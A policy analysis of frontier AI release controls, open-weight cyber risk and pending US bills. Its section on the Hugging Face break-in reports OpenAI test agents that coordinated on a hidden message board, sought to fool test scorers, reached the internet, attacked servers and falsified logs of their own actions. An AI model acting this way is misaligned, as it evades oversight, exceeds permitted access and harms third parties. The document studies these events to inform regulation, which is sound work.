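UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, evaluated Kimi K3 in the interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. In separate tests, each model had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, and break into a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

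| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser flaws on which the model gained full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected organisations but does not show one to a well-run bank. The testers could warn people about K3, but they had no power to delay the release of its weights.

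Moonshot took more care with its next version, K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October and released as open weights in early November. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used in later training, but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version that had not had this treatment.

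The treatment roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33% on the same test, as The Next Web reported in October. The score therefore rose by 48 points instead of about 57, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming will be fairly good at attacking programs, even if it isn't trained to do so.

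The sixth may still have mattered. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, scored 85.7% on the same test in the results ITHome printed, which the untreated version would have beaten but the published version did not. Restoring missing knowledge is also harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to supply the missing training. But anyone with the weights can try, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much effort it would take.

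Other Chinese companies have become more cautious too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

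### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. The estimated lag depends on the tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on those with private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
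| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

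The private benchmarks may well be more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice and put it about six months behind.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. The lag AISI reported in July was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of AISI's July range, but the two groups used different tests. ITHome reported that in early November K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions.

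### How long a block can deny a capability

Suppose open models trail closed ones by L months, and a government blocks a closed model t months after its release. A comparable open model should appear about L − t months after the block begins. If the block lasts D months, it keeps the capability from the public for at most D or L − t months, whichever is shorter.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even if the US government had permanently blocked it that day, by June anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. The block would have delayed public access to that level of performance on those tasks by four months.

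Epoch AI's estimate for hacking gives an L of 6 to 7 months for Fable 5, which had been out for three days when Commerce acted. An indefinite order would have denied the public a comparable hacking ability until between early December 2026 and early January 2027. The actual order lasted 18 days, about a tenth as long. Early evidence suggests the estimate isn't far off. In ITHome's table, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on the browser-attack benchmark in November, against 83.0 for Fable 5.1, a later version of the blocked model.

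The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **No rival offers the same thing.** If another company sells hosted access to an equally capable model, the block denies the public nothing from the first day.
- The lag on the tests matches the lag on the skill that worries officials, which might be longer or shorter.
- Open developers will keep up. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they can match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.
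- They will also keep publishing. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship's weights shows that they may not.
- The block itself does not change L.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction. If Chinese laboratories improve their models by distilling American ones, cutting off access might slow them down. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. thezvi thought K3 had learned partly from Claude, probably Fable. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when K3 launched, so it can hardly explain most of K3's ability.

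A block might also shorten the lag by driving customers and money to open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. They call this a response to the order. Z.ai may have chosen its words, and perhaps the date, with the order in mind, but it could not have trained the model overnight. They also report that Chinese open models handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from under 2% of all traffic in late 2024. Most of that rise must have causes older than the June order. Their broader point is still good, because a foreign company that lost Fable 5 without warning has a reason to keep a model that nobody can switch off.

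Even a few weeks' delay can help if defenders have a specific job they can finish in that time. Suppose Wren has found flaws in hospital software, the manufacturer can write patches in ten days, and hospitals need another ten to install them. A three-week block would be long enough. The delay would help much less against a danger that defenders need years to prepare for, such as a new biological weapon.

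Installing security fixes is as important as writing them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. A manufacturer that takes a month to deliver a published fix may leave its users worse off than before.

Defenders also need to keep their access while everyone else waits. The June order failed here because allied governments lost access to Mythos too. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people who have the best closed models. If a block takes those models away from defenders, they can't use that time to prepare.

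### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. AISI warns about their risks but also lists their advantages. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own work and run it privately, so patients' data never reaches the developer. The developer can't change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, which some safety research requires. Open models are often cheaper too. One run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2.

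Defenders use open models as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the site used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that this was overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, which Ding and Anderson cite.

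These benefits come from open models in general, and most open models are well behind the frontier. Withholding one very dangerous model would do little harm to a hospital that could still download a slightly weaker one. The benefits are therefore a strong argument against a broad ban on publishing weights, but a much weaker argument against delaying a particular model that has done alarmingly well in tests.

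### Possible responses

Reviewing a model before its weights are published is the most useful response, because officials can't correct a mistake afterward. According to The Next Web, the current US review doesn't cover open models yet. This gets the priority backwards, since officials can still correct a mistake about a hosted model after its release.

K3's release suggests a practical way to run such a review. A developer could offer hosted access first and publish the weights after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, unless testers found a specified danger. Outsiders would see how people misused the model while the developer could still turn it off. Moonshot's 11 days were enough for a preliminary test, but the agencies based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark. A fixed limit would also protect open developers from an agency that never finished its review.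 A developer with too little computing power to run a public service would need another way to comply, such as giving testers private access. Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the demand.

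**Duties on hosting sites** would mainly hinder casual users. A law could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove a named model's files within a day or two of an order. A duty on companies that run models for customers would probably achieve more, because very few people can run a model of K3's size themselves. These companies could also check for misuse instead of dropping the model. Either duty should require a published order and allow an appeal, because otherwise officials could get a lawful model removed just by phoning the company.

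A ban on foreign models would be a poor way to deny anyone a capability. The US government could try one under the Commerce Department's rules on information technology from foreign adversaries, which the department used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on Kimi could stop American companies from using it, but would not stop a hacker in another country from using it to attack an American hospital. It would also deprive the hospital of a cheap tool for its own defence. The sanctions law behind the rules protects "informational materials", and Kimi's supporters could argue that weights qualify. A ban might make more sense if officials feared hidden flaws in the model rather than its capabilities.

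China's own government has far more power over Chinese models, and has begun to use that power. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI with powerful hacking abilities and require licences for the weights of frontier models. A model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 operations in training or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", so the draft may be narrower than Colville suggests.

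Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public. It would also grant "automatic" licences for open-source exports, so it may add little more than paperwork. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while officials consider comments on the draft. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during that period, so the new regime has not stopped open releases. But if Beijing began refusing licences, L could grow by many months, an effect that no American order against an American company could have.

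An international agreement could build on this. Few countries have laboratories that can train such a model, and a breach would be easy to detect because the model would be published openly. The agreement might cover only models above a set level of ability in hacking or biology, with testers from more than one country. The joint British and American test of K3 is a start. There is also some common ground with China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a safety framework from two bodies under China's internet regulator that treats the abuse of open models and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as risks. But the framework isn't binding, and open models have won Chinese companies customers around the world. China would want something in return for restricting them, and the United States would have to accept limits on American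 open models too.

An agreement would also have to work almost every time, because if one laboratory broke it and published the weights, the other countries could impose penalties but could not get the weights back. Hospital software still needs to be repaired, whatever governments agree about publication.

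## Internal use, size thresholds and other activity that release rules miss

A model can do harm before its developer offers it to anyone. Release rules are based on the assumption that a model is safe while it stays on the developer's own machines, so officials get involved only when the developer wants others to use it. Before then, the developer may run the model for months, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would get and with access to the company's network. If the developer never plans a release, the rules never trigger a review.

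### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of them attacked Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The company was running many agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, and meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers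 and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

No release rule would have applied to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. By the time OpenAI disclosed Sol's role on 21 July, it was the company's latest publicly available model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), and the White House had cleared its launch.

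The public version of Sol, however, had safeguards that OpenAI switched off for the test. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal set-up can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. A reviewer could therefore have correctly judged the public product acceptable while learning little about how the same model would behave inside OpenAI.

Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and it missed several chances. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the company rebuilt the system that hosted the board and resumed testing, but the people in charge did not know what the agents had been using it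 for, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government agency could hardly act that quickly, so a rule on internal use would have to rely heavily on the developer's own ability to stop the activity.

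The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of this kind across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover the break-in?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, present it as an answer to the break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the break-in may not qualify, and HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that it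 would fall outside the law entirely. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026), which probably explains the mismatch.

Without the exclusion, the break-in would fit the bill's criteria well. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, which is one of the four kinds of incident that allow an order. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, which arguably counts as concealment from monitoring, another of the four.

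The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a planned benchmark run fits the ordinary meaning of those words. The government might have a stronger argument based on the events of May, when agents first used a message board and reached the internet during training, which is not testing. Under the bill, a company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If one team's observation in late May counted as awareness, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

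The bill's definition of a covered company is also a problem, because the company's $500 million of revenue must come from "such technology". If that phrase means one particular model, the bill excludes the prototype and every new model in its first calendar year, since a new model earned nothing the year before. Congress is unlikely to want that, so a more sensible reading is that a company qualifies through its established products, and officials can then issue orders about any of its large models, including internal ones.

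The bill probably would not have covered the July attack. The homeland security secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and technology by regulation, but not the definition of an incident, so only Congress could fix the testing exclusion. It could amend the bill so that the exclusion stops applying once a model affects computers outside the test. Companies could still test for dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment without risking a shutdown order if they found it.

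### Rules that do reach internal use

The FRONTIER Act, the other emergency-powers bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, expressly covers internal use. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that its developer had never offered to anyone. Large developers would have to send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and licensed auditors would have to examine those risks at the very largest developers. Any frontier developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

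An emergency order would still require a catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But the secretary could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital network.

The bigger difficulty is that officials would learn about an internal model mainly from its developer. OpenAI's own security leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, so an official reading a quarterly summary would have been unlikely to recognize it.

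Existing law covers less. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the European Commission could not have ordered the prototype's withdrawal. A US export-control letter can restrict foreign employees' access to a model's weights, but it does not stop their American colleagues from running the model.

### Three sets of thresholds

Even a rule that covers internal use applies only to models or companies above a certain size.

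| Rule | Computing threshold | Money threshold | What it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (law) | More than 10^25 operations in training | None | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), any frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | None | Incident reports, release reports and possible emergency orders |
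| FRONTIER Act, large developer | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A safety framework, yearly audits of compliance with it and summaries of internal risks |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing that would cost more than $100 million at market prices | At least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year | A duty to keep a working off switch, and possible shutdown orders |

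Tarnside, an invented company, has a model called Plover. It used 9 × 10^25 operations for Plover's main training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If a dollar rents enough computing for 7 × 10^17 operations, Plover's computing is worth about $157 million. Over three years Tarnside has spent $4 billion on AI and taken in $900 million, including $400 million last year.

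Plover exceeds the EU threshold 11 times over. If Tarnside sells it in Europe, the company must assess and reduce its systemic risks, and the Commission can order the company to withdraw it.

Plover counts as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act only because the Act includes reinforcement learning in the compute total. If Tarnside had stopped training after the main run, at 9 × 10^25 operations, the Act would not apply to Plover. Tarnside is a large developer but not a very large one, so it would need a safety framework but not a licensed auditor.

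The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to Tarnside. Plover meets the Act's threshold for computing costs, but Tarnside's revenue last year was $100 million below the revenue threshold. Officials therefore could not use the Act to order a shutdown, however badly Plover behaved.

If Tarnside kept Plover for its own staff, most of the EU duties would not apply, but the FRONTIER Act still would. However, the bill's revenue test works badly for internal use. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors and sold nothing would not be a "large" developer, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. It would not have to provide regular summaries of internal risks, even though it used its models only internally. Officials could still issue an emergency order if they learned of the danger some other way.

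The sponsors' June discussion draft set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their July bill sets it much lower, which brings in companies that spend heavily but sell little. Removing the revenue test for duties on internal use would go further, applying those duties to such companies whatever their revenue.

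### How thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability now takes *C* operations, the legal threshold is *T* operations, and the computing required halves every *h* months. The requirement falls to the threshold after *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*) months, and later models can have the ability without being covered. If *C* is 4 × 10^26, *T* is 10^26 and *h* is 12, this takes two years.

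The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider such efficiency gains when they review the computing threshold. These gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Act only lets officials raise it. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can change the EU threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

Another problem with a dollar threshold is that computing prices change. If the price of rented computing halved, Plover's training would be worth about $79 million, below the AI Kill Switch Act's line, even though the model had not changed. The bill refers to the "prevailing" market price but does not make clear whether that means the price when the company trained the model or the price today.

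Distillation can also produce a capable model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts computing used to modify an existing model, but a new model trained from scratch on Plover's answers is not a modification, so the new model's total would apparently leave out the 1.1 × 10^26 operations used to make Plover. A recital in the EU's Act does count computing used to generate training data, though it is less clear how this applies when a different company made the original model.

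None of the three rules counts the computing used when someone runs a model. Yet OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort mainly drove the break-in. Agents also pooled their work across separate tests, which let them do things none could have done alone. OpenAI said the prototype was considerably more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but about the same size. A size threshold would therefore have treated the two models alike.

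### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are a better guide to a model's danger than its size. They would flag a small model that can hack into hospital systems but pass a huge one that only translates poetry. The federal voluntary review already uses such a test, a classified hacking benchmark.

Even a published test would cause disputes like the one over how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. Results also depend on how much computing power testers allow and which safeguards they leave on. The test behind the break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Some tasks were impossible, so a low score could partly reflect flaws in the test.

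A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, but can't test the model's abilities until at least some of the training is done. The two measures therefore work best together. Officials can use a computing threshold to determine who must notify them and run tests, then use the test results to decide whether a restriction is justified. Revenue is a poor guide to which developers have dangerous models, though it is a reasonable guide to whether they can afford an auditor.

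### Previews, updates and moving abroad

A developer can also offer a model to a few customers, change it after release or move its operations to another country.

| Rule | Internal use | Limited preview | Update to a released model | Move abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal review (in force, voluntary) | No | Yes, before partners get access | Not publicly known | No |
| Export-control letter (in force) | Foreign staff | Foreign users, if use counts as an export | Depends on the letter | Yes, if weights leave the country |
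| EU AI Act (in force) | Mostly no | Probably, if it is commercial and in the EU | Yes | Yes, while the company sells in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Yes, if the change is substantial | Yes, while the company does business with the US |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Doubtful | Yes, if the company meets the revenue test | Yes, on the same condition | The bill sets no limit on location |

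OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations would probably count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act. The bill exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a developer might describe its early customers as testers. That description would be hard to defend if the customers were using the model for their own work. If a preview were confidential for security reasons, the developer could postpone its public report as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department first.

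It is harder to define which updates require a new report. The FRONTIER Act requires one after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a company deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Adding a feature or publishing the weights can qualify. But if Tarnside retrained Plover to be much better at hacking without otherwise changing the product, it could argue that it had not changed the deployment. The government could reply that the retrained model was new and needed a report anyway. The department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria, which should cover changes in ability as well as in the product.

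A company that moved abroad would still face release rules if it wanted American or European customers. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on its market. The move might also need permission, because sending unpublished weights out of the United States is the clearest case of an export, and Commerce could require a licence by letter. The FRONTIER Act's definition of affiliates has a drafting flaw, however. It covers companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The clause on people who act together with the developer would probably cover most such subsidiaries, but Congress could remove the doubt with a small change to the wording.

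Enforcement would be much harder against a laboratory that had no American assets, sold nothing to Americans and used its models only internally. Its agents could still attack American computers. OpenAI's prototype, for example, had no customers when it reached Hugging Face.

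## Who should be able to stop a release, and who should be able to overrule them

Two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block a release. In November he again called for such a law, this time also covering training and internal use. Most of his critics accept that a frontier model could be dangerous, but they dispute whether any official should be able to refuse a release, and who could correct an official's wrong decision.

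### Blocking a model after outside tests

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, to test every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The release of a model that failed would be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The power would cover only those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

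Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, which is why Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws. He says the company has seen the problem in its own voluntary safety policies, where 95% of the effort spent on a fixed list of requirements can easily go to items that turn out to matter very little. He came to support going beyond transparency laws mainly because Mythos Preview showed that the hacking danger was real, so legislators could now write rules for a danger they understood.

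*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and for a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. It would not restrict release, so a company could apparently sell the model to the public before its own researchers could use it to build the next one.

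Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). These are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the wait should be longer.

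It would also be hard to police. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt, but much research could count as either safety or capability work. Anthropic has started a voluntary 14-day version in which it decides for itself which research counts as safety work, a complaint made in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

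Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If testing and paperwork cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.075% for a company with revenue of $40 billion, but 7.5% for Tarnside, the invented company with revenue of $400 million.

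Sacks's best evidence is the computing threshold of 10^25 operations in a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The largest current models use about 100 times as much, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Sacks argues that a start-up that only fine-tuned an open-weight model of that size would presumably face all the same duties. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

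The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay has such a limit. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model would be exempt. The draft bill that Sacks attacked came later and may be broader, but Congress could answer his objection by copying the framework's limits.

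Two other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A company that wanted to use regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. Amodei asks for neither, in passages that the blogger Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under his plan, a company that complied with the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness, and states could mostly set stricter rules than Congress.

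Anthropic still has a large commercial interest in the outcome. It listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay, and the shares rose on the day Amodei published it. Tech Trenches concedes that the rise proves little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. OhmyNews adds that Google had just released Gemini 4, which by some accounts beat Claude at programming, so a slowdown for everyone would have suited Anthropic. This interest is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic choose the threshold, but it doesn't justify rejecting outside testing, because the merits of testing don't depend on who proposed it.

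Sacks has also asked why the leading companies need a law at all. "You guys are the frontier", he told Amodei and Sam Altman in a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He argued that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the risk of huge lawsuits already gave them a reason to. Anthropic had addressed this argument in June. According to the newspaper Dawn, it said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one.

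Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders have only the company's word for the original date and the delay. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it also weakens Sacks's case for relying on voluntary restraint, because nobody can check whether a company has kept its promise.

### No approval before release

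Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the most complete case against prior approval in May, after a White House adviser raised the idea that companies should have to prove their models safe. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he warned that once a release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". He noted that the aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers replace their models within months.

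Amodei's favourite example is therefore also one of the best arguments against him. He makes a similar complaint about drug regulators, whose approval process typically takes seven to eight years, and fears that they will hold up medicines that AI helps to discover. A short legal deadline would answer much of this objection. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, and testing a model does not require a flight programme or a clinical trial. But a regulator that finds the deadline too tight will ask for more time, and legislators will struggle to refuse after an accident.

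Castro also objects that a model is an information product, closer to a book than to a drug, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring approval beforehand. Even the narrow rule that makes former national security officials submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. The comparison with books works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but much less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because software that can attack a server by itself does more than convey information. Castro's last objection is that foreign open-weight models would remain available. Their availability limits what any American block can achieve.

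Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the June executive order because it disclaimed licensing, but he thought that a review with classified benchmarks "can grow teeth later". His example, in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), is the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s, when it kept strict limits on encryption exports and proposed a chip, called Clipper, that would have let officials read coded messages. Stout thinks such rules can protect established companies and slow down new ones long before anyone admits it.

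Stout made this prediction on the day Trump signed the order, and it came true within the month. He was less convincing when he argued that models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so no single release adds enough risk to justify its own review. That may be true of most releases, but Britain's AI Security Institute had already seen unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two models in April.

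The June order gave these critics their best evidence. The R Street Institute objected that the Commerce Department had singled out a company already in dispute with the administration and left GPT-5.5 alone, although the same bypass worked on it. The institute warned that the order would remain "a standing policy tool" for this administration and any later one. But the order also exposed a weakness in the critics' position, because the department issued it without a licensing law, and officials can still use export-control letters if Congress passes nothing.

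Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute drew that conclusion in July in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). He still thought an AI equivalent of the drug regulator was a bad idea, because it would favour established companies and punish those politicians disliked. But a regulator created by law would at least have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it. He called the existing arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and asked Congress to replace it with a clear law limited to significant risks. On this point he is closer to Amodei than their starting points would suggest.

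### A temporary power with checks from outside

The Center for American Progress and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give officials a temporary power to stop models. The case for this is that officials will respond to emergencies with whatever law is at hand, so it is better to give them a suitable one that requires written findings, a time limit and review by a judge. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman have described informal regulation by the president as less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the June order and the request to OpenAI, both of which ended in private negotiations.

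The position also has political advantages. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Before the midterm elections, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block models it considered unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

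Critics who want stronger regulation reply that an emergency power comes too late. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who works on AI in the House, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and says that audits by private companies aren't enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns. Officials can use an emergency power only once they notice a danger, and if a model is used only inside the company or its weights have already been published, they may not notice until after the damage is done.

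Companies have the opposite complaint, that even a temporary block can do lasting harm in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart. The FRONTIER Act would keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days. Its sponsors could meet this objection and still keep the power to block releases by letting someone outside the Commerce Department review an order in its first week.

### Testing without a veto

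Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who called the June order baffling, proposed with Kevin Frazier that the government should test models before release but have no power to stop them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has been a senior fellow, explained why. It complained that under the current system "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The administration itself did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. Without a standard for what counts as safe, the government is poorly placed to decide which models to block.

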